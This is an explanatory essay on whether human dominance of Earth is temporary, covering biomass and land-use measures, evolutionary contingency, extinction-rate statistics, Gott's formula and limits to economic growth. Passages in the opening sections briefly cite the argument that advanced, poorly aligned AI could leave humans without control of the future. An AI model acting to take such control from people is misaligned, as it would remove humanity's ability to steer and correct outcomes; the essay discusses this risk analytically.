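# Is human dominance of the Earth temporary? The arguments that humans may lose control of the planet, and the objections

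## What human dominance is and how long it has lasted

Human dominance of the Earth means that human wishes now usually prevail when they conflict with the interests of other species. People decide which forests become pasture, which rivers keep their fish and which wild animals keep a habitat. No other species makes comparable decisions about people. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, traces predictions of the end of human dominance back to 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

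Current arguments draw mainly on evolutionary biology and artificial intelligence (AI) research, and they use a few technical terms. Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of copies. It doesn't require genes or living cells, which is why some writers apply it to languages and software. Advanced AI means machine systems that would equal or surpass people across most mental work, including planning and research. Alignment is how well an AI system's goals match what its developers, or humanity, want, and even a very capable system can be badly aligned.

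### Dominance and control

*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in the research group AI Impacts' online catalogue of arguments about AI, contains a narrow version of the definition of dominance: when humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, what humans want tends to happen. One can check this version because it concerns who wins conflicts, not which species is most numerous, most admirable or best adapted. The broader definition includes the word "usually" because people regularly lose to locusts, rats and drug-resistant bacteria. Human dominance is strongest over large animals, which need land that people can take, and much weaker over insects and microbes.

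Control, by contrast, is the ability of humans, together, to steer large outcomes and to reverse them when they go wrong. Climate change is a clear example of the difference. People have warmed the planet by burning coal, oil and gas, but the warming is an unintended result of billions of separate decisions, and governments that have agreed to limit it have not yet stopped it.

Control also comes in degrees, as whaling shows. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million today, mainly because of industrial hunting, most of which took place in the middle of the twentieth century. Governments agreed to ban commercial hunting of the great whales about 40 years ago, but the populations have recovered only very partially since then.

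Abundance does not make a group of organisms dominant or give it control. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) used hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass, or total living mass, of every major group of organisms. Measured by carbon content, which leaves out the water in living bodies, bacteria come to about 70 gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) and humans to about 0.06. The bacterial figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it would be more than a hundred times the human figure. Bacteria have enormous effects on soils, oceans and human health, but they do not direct events. Neither do cattle, which slightly outweigh people in total and are so numerous only because people breed them.

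An argument about dominance therefore needs a further step to become an argument about control, though writers often move from one to the other. The argument that AI Impacts summarise begins with humans prevailing over animals in disputes about land and ends with humans losing "control over the future". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom they quote, includes both ideas when he asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines more intelligent than they are.

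### The measures

The most familiar measure of dominance is the share of all mammal mass made up of humans and their livestock. In the census by Bar-On and colleagues, that share is about 96%, with livestock holding about 0.1 gigatonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 and wild mammals 0.007. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) makes a new estimate from counts of individual species, given in live weight, which is about six times the weight of the carbon. It puts livestock at roughly 630 million tonnes and humans at 390 million, against 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals (plausible range 13 to 38 million) and 40 million tonnes of wild marine mammals (20 to 80 million). Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) converts these figures to shares of 36% for humans, 59% for livestock and pets, and 5% for wild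 mammals.

The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain. Researchers had global population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species, although those species account for most of the mass, and they estimated the rest with a statistical model. Santini and colleagues instead scaled up from local population densities and got 55 million tonnes from 158 species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that ten species made up about 85% of that mass, and that the method implied populations far larger than specialists accept. The dispute matters a good deal to conservationists, but it makes little difference here because wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the total if the figure were 55 million tonnes instead of 20.

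Farmland comes closer to the definition of dominance, because a field or pasture is mostly a place where human use has already prevailed over other uses. Glaciers cover about 10% of the world's land, and deserts and other barren ground cover another 14%. Researchers call the rest habitable land, and agriculture uses 44% of it, or about 48 million square kilometres, according to Our World in Data. That is about five times the area of the United States. Livestock account for 80% of this farmland, counting both grazing land and cropland used for animal feed.

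A third comparison is between the mass of what people have made and the mass of all living things. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) added up the concrete, gravel, bricks, asphalt, metal, glass, plastic and worked wood in objects still in use. In 1900 this mass equalled about 3% of the mass of living things. It has since doubled roughly every 20 years, and they estimate that it overtook living mass in 2020, give or take six years. That date is based on dry weights, but counting the water in living things moves it to about 2037, give or take ten years. The 2020 date also relies on projections for the last years of the series.

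Human-made mass is also limited as a measure of dominance because almost all of it comes from rock and minerals, so a tonne of new concrete need not mean a tonne less of anything living. It reflects the scale of human activity more than who prevails in a conflict. The same is true of movement, which Rosenberg, Milo and colleagues (2025) measured by multiplying the mass of a species by the distance it travels in a year. Human movement, including travel in vehicles and aircraft, is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Human walking alone is about six times the animals' total.

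### How long it has lasted

*Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* dates the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago and reports that the human population grew from one billion to eight billion in barely two centuries. For most of that time, people had little effect on any of these measures. According to estimates collected by Our World in Data, land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total around 100,000 years ago, and nearly all of them were wild.

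The first large change was the loss of big animals. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, roughly half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out, and Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes. It is hard to say how much living mass disappeared with them. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, a review of later evidence, objects that the usual pre-extinction baseline rests on a single estimate from 2008, and that campaigners and journalists have repeated the resulting comparison without mentioning its uncertainty. If grazing animals were more abundant than that estimate implies, wild mammals have declined more steeply than the usual figures suggest, and total mammal mass has grown less.

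Farming began about 12,000 years ago, but people were already altering land far beyond the first fields. In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) combined archaeological evidence with maps of past population and land use. They concluded that by 10,000 BCE every human society was changing its surroundings by burning, hunting, or spreading or cultivating useful plants. They also found that people have long used nearly three quarters of nature on land. Since agriculture began, the total mass of plants has fallen by about half, mostly because people cleared and managed forests.

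Farmland stayed small for a long time. A thousand years ago it covered about 4 million square kilometres, less than 4% of the land free of ice and desert, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). Today it covers twelve times as much. *Destructive by nature*, an article that compares prehistoric extinctions with the present ecological crisis, cites an earlier finding by Ellis and others that nearly half of the land biosphere was still wild in 1700 and only a quarter in 2000. This is compatible with the claim that people had shaped three quarters of the land biosphere for millennia, because "wild", in the study behind these percentages, means uninhabited and free of intensive use, so a forest that people had burned and hunted in for thousands of years could still count as wild in 1700.

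Industry then shifted the balance among mammals further towards humans and their domesticated animals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. Much of the wild mass in the 1850s was in the sea. The paper estimates that wild land mammals weighed only about 50 million tonnes in 1850, so humans and their domesticated mammals already outweighed them by about four to one, though the figure for wild land mammals is very uncertain.

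The total mass of mammals is far greater now than before farming began. Humans and cattle replaced some deer and elephants, but people also added energy that wild animals never had, through fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and crop varieties that yield far more than their wild ancestors. The present proportions among mammals therefore depend on a continuing supply of all three.

The length of human dominance depends on what one counts. People became able to help wipe out the largest animals on a continent tens of thousands of years ago. People and their herds came to outweigh wild land mammals at some point after farming began and before 1850, and people took over most of the land surface in the last three centuries. The mass of what humans have built matched the mass of the rest of life only around 2020. Boudry and Friederich say that humans have been the dominant species for "at least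 several millennia", which is a reasonable middle estimate but not a measurement. Even the longest of these periods covers only about a sixth of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

No comparable series exists for control. To steer an outcome for the whole planet, people must measure it and then agree across borders on what to do, and cases such as the whaling ban are all recent. Humans dominated other animals for thousands of years before they could attempt this.

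### Chance, dependence and prediction

People who call human dominance temporary may be making any of several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that humans came to dominate by chance, so that a slightly different history would have given the position to another species or to none. The evidence for or against this claim lies in the past. Another is that dominance depends on conditions that may lapse, such as a climate that suits farming, a supply of energy, or the absence of a more capable rival. Testing this claim requires listing the conditions and assessing how secure each one is. A third claim, that dominance will end, goes further than the other two. It has little content without a time frame, because an end within a hundred years is a very different forecast from an end before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

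None of these claims implies the others. A family may owe its fortune to a lottery ticket and keep the money for ten generations. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and depends on dikes and pumps that could fail, but the Dutch have kept most of it dry for centuries and may continue to do so. Even if humans were bound to become dominant, they might still lose their dominance by building something that displaces them.

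The word "contingent" is ambiguous here. It can mean that human dominance arose from conditions that could have been different, or that it depends on conditions that could cease to hold. Neither meaning implies that human dominance is fragile or will end soon.

### Ways in which it could end

Extinction is the simplest case. If no humans remain, dominance and control both end, and nobody is left to restore either.

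A collapse of civilisation would mean the loss of states, industry and long-distance trade, with people still alive. Humans would lose control over planetary outcomes almost at once, since that control depends on such institutions. Their dominance might partly survive. Foragers with fire and simple weapons were already changing ecosystems on every inhabited continent 12,000 years ago, and survivors of a collapse would probably still overpower most large animals near them, even as farmland and herds shrank. The main difference from extinction is that the survivors or their descendants might also rebuild.

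The remaining possibility is that humans survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but without control. Human decisions would no longer determine large outcomes, and people could not reverse the ones they disliked. Most writers who discuss this possibility have advanced AI in mind, and they do not always say whether they mean losing control of one system or of the course of the world. This ending is the hardest to detect with the measures above, because none of them would have to change. People and their livestock could still make up 95% of mammal mass, and people could still farm 44% of the habitable land. Humans could therefore lose control and still dominate other species, strictly defined.

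## What evolutionary history suggests about how long dominance lasts

The fossil record contains many species and groups that flourished for a time and then disappeared. Writers have drawn two main arguments from it about how long human dominance will last. The argument from chance is that humans owe their position to accidents that could easily have gone another way, so their position is insecure. The argument from duration is a projection of how much time remains, based on the lifespans of earlier species or the age of our own.

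### Replaying the tape of life

The best-known version of the argument from chance comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. The book is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation that preserves sea animals from about 500 million years ago, many of them with body plans unlike anything alive today. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the tape of life to that ancient sea, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and running it again to "see if the repetition looks at all like the original". Gould expected a very different result. He saw no sign that the few surviving body plans were better than the lost ones, and *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* reports that he compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If a small swimming animal called *Pikaia* had died out, there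 might have been no vertebrates. Even in a million replays, he doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", a line that *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes before arguing against him.

The mechanism behind Gould's lottery is that a mass extinction may favour completely different properties from those that natural selection favours for most of the Earth's history, as the palaeontologist Foote explained in a 1998 review. A trait that helps an animal outcompete its neighbours for ten million years may be useless in the year after an asteroid strikes.

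Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution* (2010), he calls evolution "remarkably predictable" because of convergence, the repeated evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Conway Morris's explanation, as *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises it, is that there are a finite number of ways to survive on Earth, and each has a finite number of engineering solutions. Foote gives cone snails as an example. A replay of evolution might never produce them, but it would probably produce predators on the sea floor.

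The example also shows that Gould and Conway Morris were partly answering different questions. Gould was asking whether the same species would return, and Conway Morris whether some species would fill the same role. For human dominance, the role matters more, because the question is whether some animal would have acquired enough technology to override the rest. The evidence from convergence is mixed. Parts of human intelligence have evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses both use tools, and Mills and colleagues point out that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. But the whole combination that led to farming and industry has appeared in only one known lineage in more than half a billion years of animal life, and we can't infer how often it would evolve from the forty origins of the eye.

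### The asteroid, the Neanderthals and a disputed near-extinction

About 66 million years ago an asteroid roughly ten kilometres wide hit what is now Mexico, and all the dinosaurs except birds died out. Mammals had already existed for well over 100 million years, but most were small, and they diversified into large grazers and predators only after the impact. This strongly supports Gould's argument, because the asteroid's path had nothing to do with how well adapted the animals were. Without the impact, dinosaurs might have remained the largest land animals for tens of millions of years more, and apes might never have evolved. A defender of convergence can reply that crows descend from dinosaurs, so a tool-using species could have come from that branch instead. Nobody can rerun evolution without the impact to test either claim.

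A species might also be replaced by a close relative, as the Neanderthals may have been. They lived in Europe and western Asia and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their range. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) considers it likely that our lineage drove some other human species to extinction, but researchers still disagree about whether the Neanderthals were among them. Climate and small numbers may have mattered too, and the two populations interbred, so some Neanderthal genes survive in people today. If modern humans did displace the Neanderthals, human intelligence looks unique partly because humans eliminated the species closest to them in intelligence. Had history gone slightly differently, both species might have survived, or only the Neanderthals.

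A much earlier population crash, if it happened, came closer to preventing modern humans from ever existing. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that our ancestors' population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. The New York Times (2023) reported this as a claim that our species "came very close to never appearing at all".

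The team's program, FitCoal, works from a tally of how many genetic variants occur in just one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Small populations lose variants, so a past crash alters the tally, and the program searches for the population history that best explains it. But different histories can produce nearly the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, found a history with only a mild decline that predicts almost the same tally as the severe crash. When they simulated genomes under the mild history, two other programs roughly recovered it, while FitCoal reported a sharp crash that had not occurred in the simulation.

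They also objected that Hu and colleagues had found the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from the closest African groups less than 100,000 years ago, so both should carry traces of anything that happened 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, also found that the model with the crash fits the genetic data worse than a comparable model without it. The fossil evidence is also unclear. In Ashworth's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer points out that several sites from the period record human occupation, so there may have been no crash, or only a local one.

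The original team still defends the bottleneck. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) describes a new paper in which the team used ten billion simulations as a benchmark. FitCoal's predictions matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and were far more accurate than those of mushi, the program that Deng and colleagues had used to find the milder history. FitCoal also recovered a severe crash from data simulated to include one. The team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which responds to the objection about Africa. But FitCoal had failed a different test, by reporting a crash in data that contained none. The bottleneck is still possible, but for now it is weak support for any argument about human luck.

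### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter gave a more general reason to think human origins improbable. In 1983 he pointed out that humans had appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the 10 billion years he expected the Sun to shine steadily. He assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it is odd that the two times are so similar.

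Carter considered how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers if nothing cut it short. If the typical time were much less than 10 billion years, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If it were much longer, most habitable planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually produce them late. He judged this last option the most plausible. He proposed that evolution would take so long because it had to pass through one or more hard steps, each "against the odds within the allowed time", as he later put it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

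The number of hard steps affects when observers should appear. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the last one therefore comes, on average, after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time available: half of it for one step, two thirds for two, five sixths for five. Carter estimated one or two. Later models of the Earth's climate suggest that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun becomes a red giant. If so, humans arrived after 70 to 80% of the time available, which fits more steps than Carter estimated. The candidates that Mills and colleagues found most often in the literature are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

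Mills and colleagues argue that an evolutionary innovation that seems to have happened only once was not necessarily improbable. It may have evolved several times in lineages that died out and left no trace, or it may have happened only once because the first lineage to succeed took the available space and shut out later ones. They also attribute the late appearance of humans to how long the Earth took to become habitable for them. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Open fires need more oxygen, about 88% of today's level.

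They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and they concede that the rise of oxygen could itself have been unlikely, in which case the improbable step would be geological rather than biological. But their alternative undercuts his main reason for believing in hard steps, the coincidence in timing. It doesn't establish that a species like ours was likely to evolve, and nobody can yet say how likely it was, because we have only one inhabited planet to study.

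### From a chance origin to an insecure present

Even if Gould and Carter were right that humans were very lucky to appear, human dominance need not be fragile. *What are the principles that govern life?* describes how all living sea urchins and sand dollars descend from one or two species that survived the end-Permian extinction, the largest known, about 252 million years ago. Whether those species were better adapted or simply lucky, their descendants have survived ever since.

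A lineage may need different conditions to arise than to persist. Mills and colleagues borrow the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for lineages that destroy the conditions they arose in and survive without them. Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it. New life could probably not start in the open today, but existing life depends on the change. Humans may have done something similar. Any animal that began to evolve towards human-like intelligence now would do so on a planet where people already occupy that role and have taken much of the land it would need. This makes a rival from the wild less likely than it was before humans spread.

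Humans are also hard to eliminate. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a very wide range of environments, and people would have to fail to understand and respond to the threat. Human dominance could still end, but its security depends on present conditions, not on the accidents of 66 million years ago.

One argument does connect the odds of our origin with our future, but it implies that an unlikely origin is good news. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that, since nobody has seen any sign of civilisations spreading through the galaxy, at least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. He called this the Great Filter. If the steps leading to humans were easy, the improbable one probably lies ahead, and civilisations usually fail before they spread. A hard step in our past could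 explain the lack of signs without such failures. The argument depends on the lack of signs being surprising, though, and Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals don't find it surprising, because they have searched very little of the sky.

The asteroid is relevant to the future because it is evidence that large shocks happen. The useful question is how often they happen, which leads to the argument from duration.

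### How long species last

*Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a normal rate of two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species, which implies an average species lifetime of 500,000 years. Other estimates are longer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include one from a fossil study of mammals over the last 66 million years, which implies an average of about 2.5 million years. Human species and their close extinct relatives have lasted somewhat less time than mammals in general, with a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 to 300,000 years, which is shorter than any of these lifetimes.

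Species do not seem to become more likely to die out as they get older, so we cannot conclude that humans have a million years or more left before old age sets in. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how many members of various groups had survived to each age, and found that the risk of extinction within a group stays roughly constant. A species that has lasted five million years is about as likely to die out in the next million as a close relative that has only just appeared. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too, so it has to keep adapting just to maintain its chances of survival.

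If a species faces a constant yearly extinction risk *μ*, its chance of surviving another *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup> and its average time remaining is 1/*μ*, however long it has already existed. With an average lifetime of two million years, a species has about a 0.5% chance of dying out in the next 10,000 years and a 39% chance in the next million. The average lifetime is therefore a poor guide to when a particular species will die out.

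The constant risk is also an average over long periods that include rare bursts of extinction. These bursts matter most for dominance because established groups usually keep their position against newcomers, an advantage that Conway Morris and others call incumbency. Large replacements tend to come after a mass extinction has removed the incumbents. Mammals, for example, took over after an asteroid had killed the large dinosaurs, not by outcompeting them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count five major mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or 18 if smaller ones are included, which is about one every 30 million years. Even at that rate, the chance of a natural mass extinction in the next 10,000 years is only about 1 in 3,000.

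There are exceptions. Competition with modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction without any global catastrophe, and human hunters helped to eliminate many of the largest land animals. In both cases the newcomers were human. The record therefore gives little reason to think humans would stay dominant if a similarly capable competitor appeared, though it contains no candidate among living animals.

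### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its present age alone. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) explains that he had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think that his visit fell at a special time in the wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it during the middle half of its existence. In that case, its future would be between one third and three times as long as its past. He predicted that the wall would stand for another two and two-thirds to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

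The 95% confidence range assumes that the visit falls in the middle 95% of the total lifetime. The future is then at most 39 times as long as the past, if only one fortieth of the lifetime has passed, and at least one thirty-ninth as long, if all but one fortieth has passed. The chance that something of age *p* ends within the next *F* years is *F*/(*p* + *F*).

Gott applied this formula to *Homo sapiens*, counting from the species' origin 200,000 years ago. Human dominance has other reasonable starting dates, such as the beginning of farming or the spread of industry around 1800, and the formula gives very different answers for them.

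| Start of the period | Age in 2026 | Time remaining (95% range) | Chance of ending within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.05% |
| Farming | 12,000 years | 310 to 468,000 years | 0.8% |
| Industry | 226 years | 6 to 8,800 years | 31% |

The result depends almost entirely on the start date chosen. The risk over the next century differs by a factor of about 600 between the top and bottom rows, even though all three rows describe the same world in the same year. If dominance began when human-made mass overtook living mass, around 2020, the lower limit would be about two months. The formula contains no rule for choosing among these dates, so a different definition of dominance can produce a short or a long future.

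When Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he applied it to all 44 plays and musicals then running in New York. He reports that all 36 that had closed by 1997 did so within the predicted range. One of them had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765. But the upper limit of the range is about 1,500 times the lower one, so such a prediction is hard to get wrong and therefore uninformative.

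Critics can also question whether the present is a random moment in the history of human dominance. Gott says that a wedding guest shouldn't use the formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see it begin. People who ask how long human dominance will last may be in a similar position, since they ask now because population, industry and weapons have changed so much in the last two centuries. The answer also depends on whether one counts people or years. Far more people are born each year now than in most of the past, so assuming that we are random people among everyone who will ever live gives an earlier end than assuming that we live in a random year.

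The formula also makes an unstated assumption about durations. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a probability on evidence, gives exactly the same result if one starts from the belief that a total lifetime *T* has a probability proportional to 1/*T*. This belief treats a total of 100 to 1,000 years as exactly as likely as one of 1 million to 10 million years. Someone who knows nothing about the matter may reasonably start there, but anyone who knows more should start from a different belief. Gott accepts a version of this when he says that statistics on human lifespans predict one person's death better than his formula does. He defends using the formula for humanity by saying that "we know only one human race".

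Van Valen's finding of a constant extinction risk is hard to reconcile with Gott's formula. If a species faces a known, constant risk, its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will survive, whereas in Gott's formula its expected remaining time grows in proportion to its age. The two are compatible only if the risk is unknown, because a long past is then evidence that the risk is low.

Gott also considered whether intelligent machines might succeed humans and last for a billion years, and thought it improbable. He argued that if such a future were coming, most intelligent observers would live in it, and asked "why am I not an intelligent machine"? His argument depends on the assumption that each of us is a random draw from a single group containing both people and machines, and so could have been a machine. Even if that assumption is right, a very long history would have early members,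 who could all reason as Gott does and be wrong.

### A limit on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use humanity's age more cautiously. They ask which levels of natural extinction risk are too high to be consistent with humans having survived so far, and don't try to predict how long humans will last.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant yearly risk of extinction, as Van Valen's finding suggests, and takes 200,000 years as a conservative age for *Homo sapiens*. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the paper rules out any higher risk. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would have been one in ten, and the paper considers the true risk likely to be lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1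 in 870,000. Over a century, these three limits correspond to risks of at most about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Because the method relies only on how long humans have survived, it covers natural dangers that nobody has identified yet.

This calculation may suffer from survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can carry it out, so perhaps humans would observe a long past even if the risk had been high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that, after *Homo sapiens* appeared, some further development such as language or science had to occur before anyone could study the question. If that development can happen at any time, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however rare it is. This is because, when the risk is high, the few species that develop science must do so quickly, before they go extinct. If species survived only 1,000 years on average, a typical scientist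 would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

The limits fail if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. They consider this implausible and point out that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also checked the result against known hazards. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide arrive about once every 6 million years, far less often than even the strictest limit would allow. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits, because by one recent estimate they happen once every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa seem to have thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. The disputed bottleneck, if it was real, would also fit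 the limits, since a low risk would produce roughly one near miss in two million years.

### Choosing the right comparison

These figures concern extinction, but humans could also lose much of their dominance if civilisation collapsed, for instance after an eruption that ruined several years' harvests. The natural risk to dominance is therefore higher than the natural risk of extinction. The 200,000-year record can't be used to set an upper limit on that risk, because for most of that time there were no farms or states to lose.

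The method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives much weaker evidence when applied to shorter periods. Farming has lasted 12,000 years, which makes a yearly risk above about 1 in 5,200 unlikely by their one-in-ten standard. Industrial society has lasted 226 years, which by the same standard rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 98. This short record is compatible with a risk that would probably end industrial society within a century or so.

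The argument from typical lifetimes also depends on what human dominance is compared with. *Tyrannosaurus rex* lasted about 2.5 million years, but dinosaurs as a group were the largest land animals for more than 130 million. Human dominance might therefore be expected to last a few million years at most if it follows the pattern of a single species, or perhaps a hundred million if it follows that of a group. Neither comparison is close, because no known earlier species farmed, burned fossil fuels or chose which other species would keep their habitats. Mills and colleagues note that traces of an industrial civilisation from tens of millions of years ago might be very hard to recognise. Nobody has found any, so human dominance is the only known case of its kind, and it is still going on.

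Technology makes humans harder to compare with ordinary mammals. It lets people live on every continent, store food and track asteroids, which lowers their extinction risk below that of an ordinary mammal, but it also creates dangers that no ordinary mammal faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their conclusion to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they judge that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Some risks are partly natural and partly human-made, such as a natural disease that spreads by aircraft. For such a disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. Wholly new dangers have no natural risk to use as a baseline. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same one-in-ten standard, humanity's survival over that time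 rules out only a yearly extinction risk from them above about 1 in 35.

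## Why powerful technology might end the present period

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about dangers as new as nuclear weapons, so people who expect technology to end the present period mostly argue from other premises. One argument starts from the premise that economic growth is now too fast to last. Another is that continued invention may eventually produce something ruinous. The first is about the economy and the second about civilisation, so each needs a further step before it applies to human dominance.

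### Growth that cannot continue

The argument from growth has four premises. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, which is extremely fast by historical standards. Physical limits prevent growth from continuing at this rate for more than several thousand years. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up and reach those limits sooner, or end in a catastrophe. At least one of these outcomes would end human dominance or human control.

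The economist Robin Hanson offers evidence for the first premise in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models total world output over two million years. Nobody measured world output before the last two centuries, so Hanson used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population figures. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so output rose roughly in step with population. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the estimates well.

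| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became the largest | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | about 140 times faster |

Hanson gives industry the odd-looking date of 2020 because the transition from farming was slow and still incomplete when he wrote. Farming had competed with foraging for land and labour and displaced it abruptly, whereas industry and farming helped each other. He also suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it didn't begin earlier.

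Hanson then asked what another jump of similar size would look like. Dividing 6.3 years by 140 or 250 gives a doubling time of one to two weeks. Similar reasoning about when the jump would happen gave dates from 1976 to 2120, two of which had already passed. In a December 2000 revision, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

"Weakly" is fair, because the forecast extrapolates from only two transitions. It has also done poorly since. In Hanson's model, the growth rate in 2020 should have been midway between the farming and industrial rates, which implies that output would double about every 12.5 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that lists successive doublings of world output, gives 15 years for the one ending in 1975, 20 years for the next, and more than 20 since. Other extrapolations have been further off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues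 fitted a curve of continuously accelerating growth to population figures, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In the autumn of 2026 the population is a little over eight billion and growing more slowly than it was in 1960.

Simple arithmetic is enough to support the second premise. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. He calculates that after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without moving faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Energy would run out sooner: Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal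 the combined output of all the galaxy's stars within 2,500 years.

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. He had already conceded that one could imagine a technology that supports whole civilisations on each atom, but said it would require a greater transformation than any in history. If so, the present period would end anyway. *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* describes another response, in which readers told him to raise the subject again in a few thousand years. They have a point, since a limit 8,200 years away is compatible with many more centuries of ordinary growth.

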